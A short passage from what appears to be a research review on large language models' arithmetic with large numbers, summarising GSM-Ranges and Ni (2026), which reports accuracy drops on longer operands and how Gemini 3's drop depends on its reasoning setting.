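GSM-Ranges holds out no numbers. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are rare in the models' training data, which would make this a density shift, but they could not inspect those data. Tests of longer operands need the same caution. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested three model families on basic number tasks with shorter and longer operands. With longer operands, exact match fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

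For Gemini 3, the drop in score on longer operands depended on how much the model reasoned before answering. At the minimal setting, its score fell from 92.5% on shorter operands to 63.4% on longer ones. At the high setting, it fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but the model used 21 times as many tokens. Reports of range tests on pretrained models should therefore give the reasoning setting along with the score.
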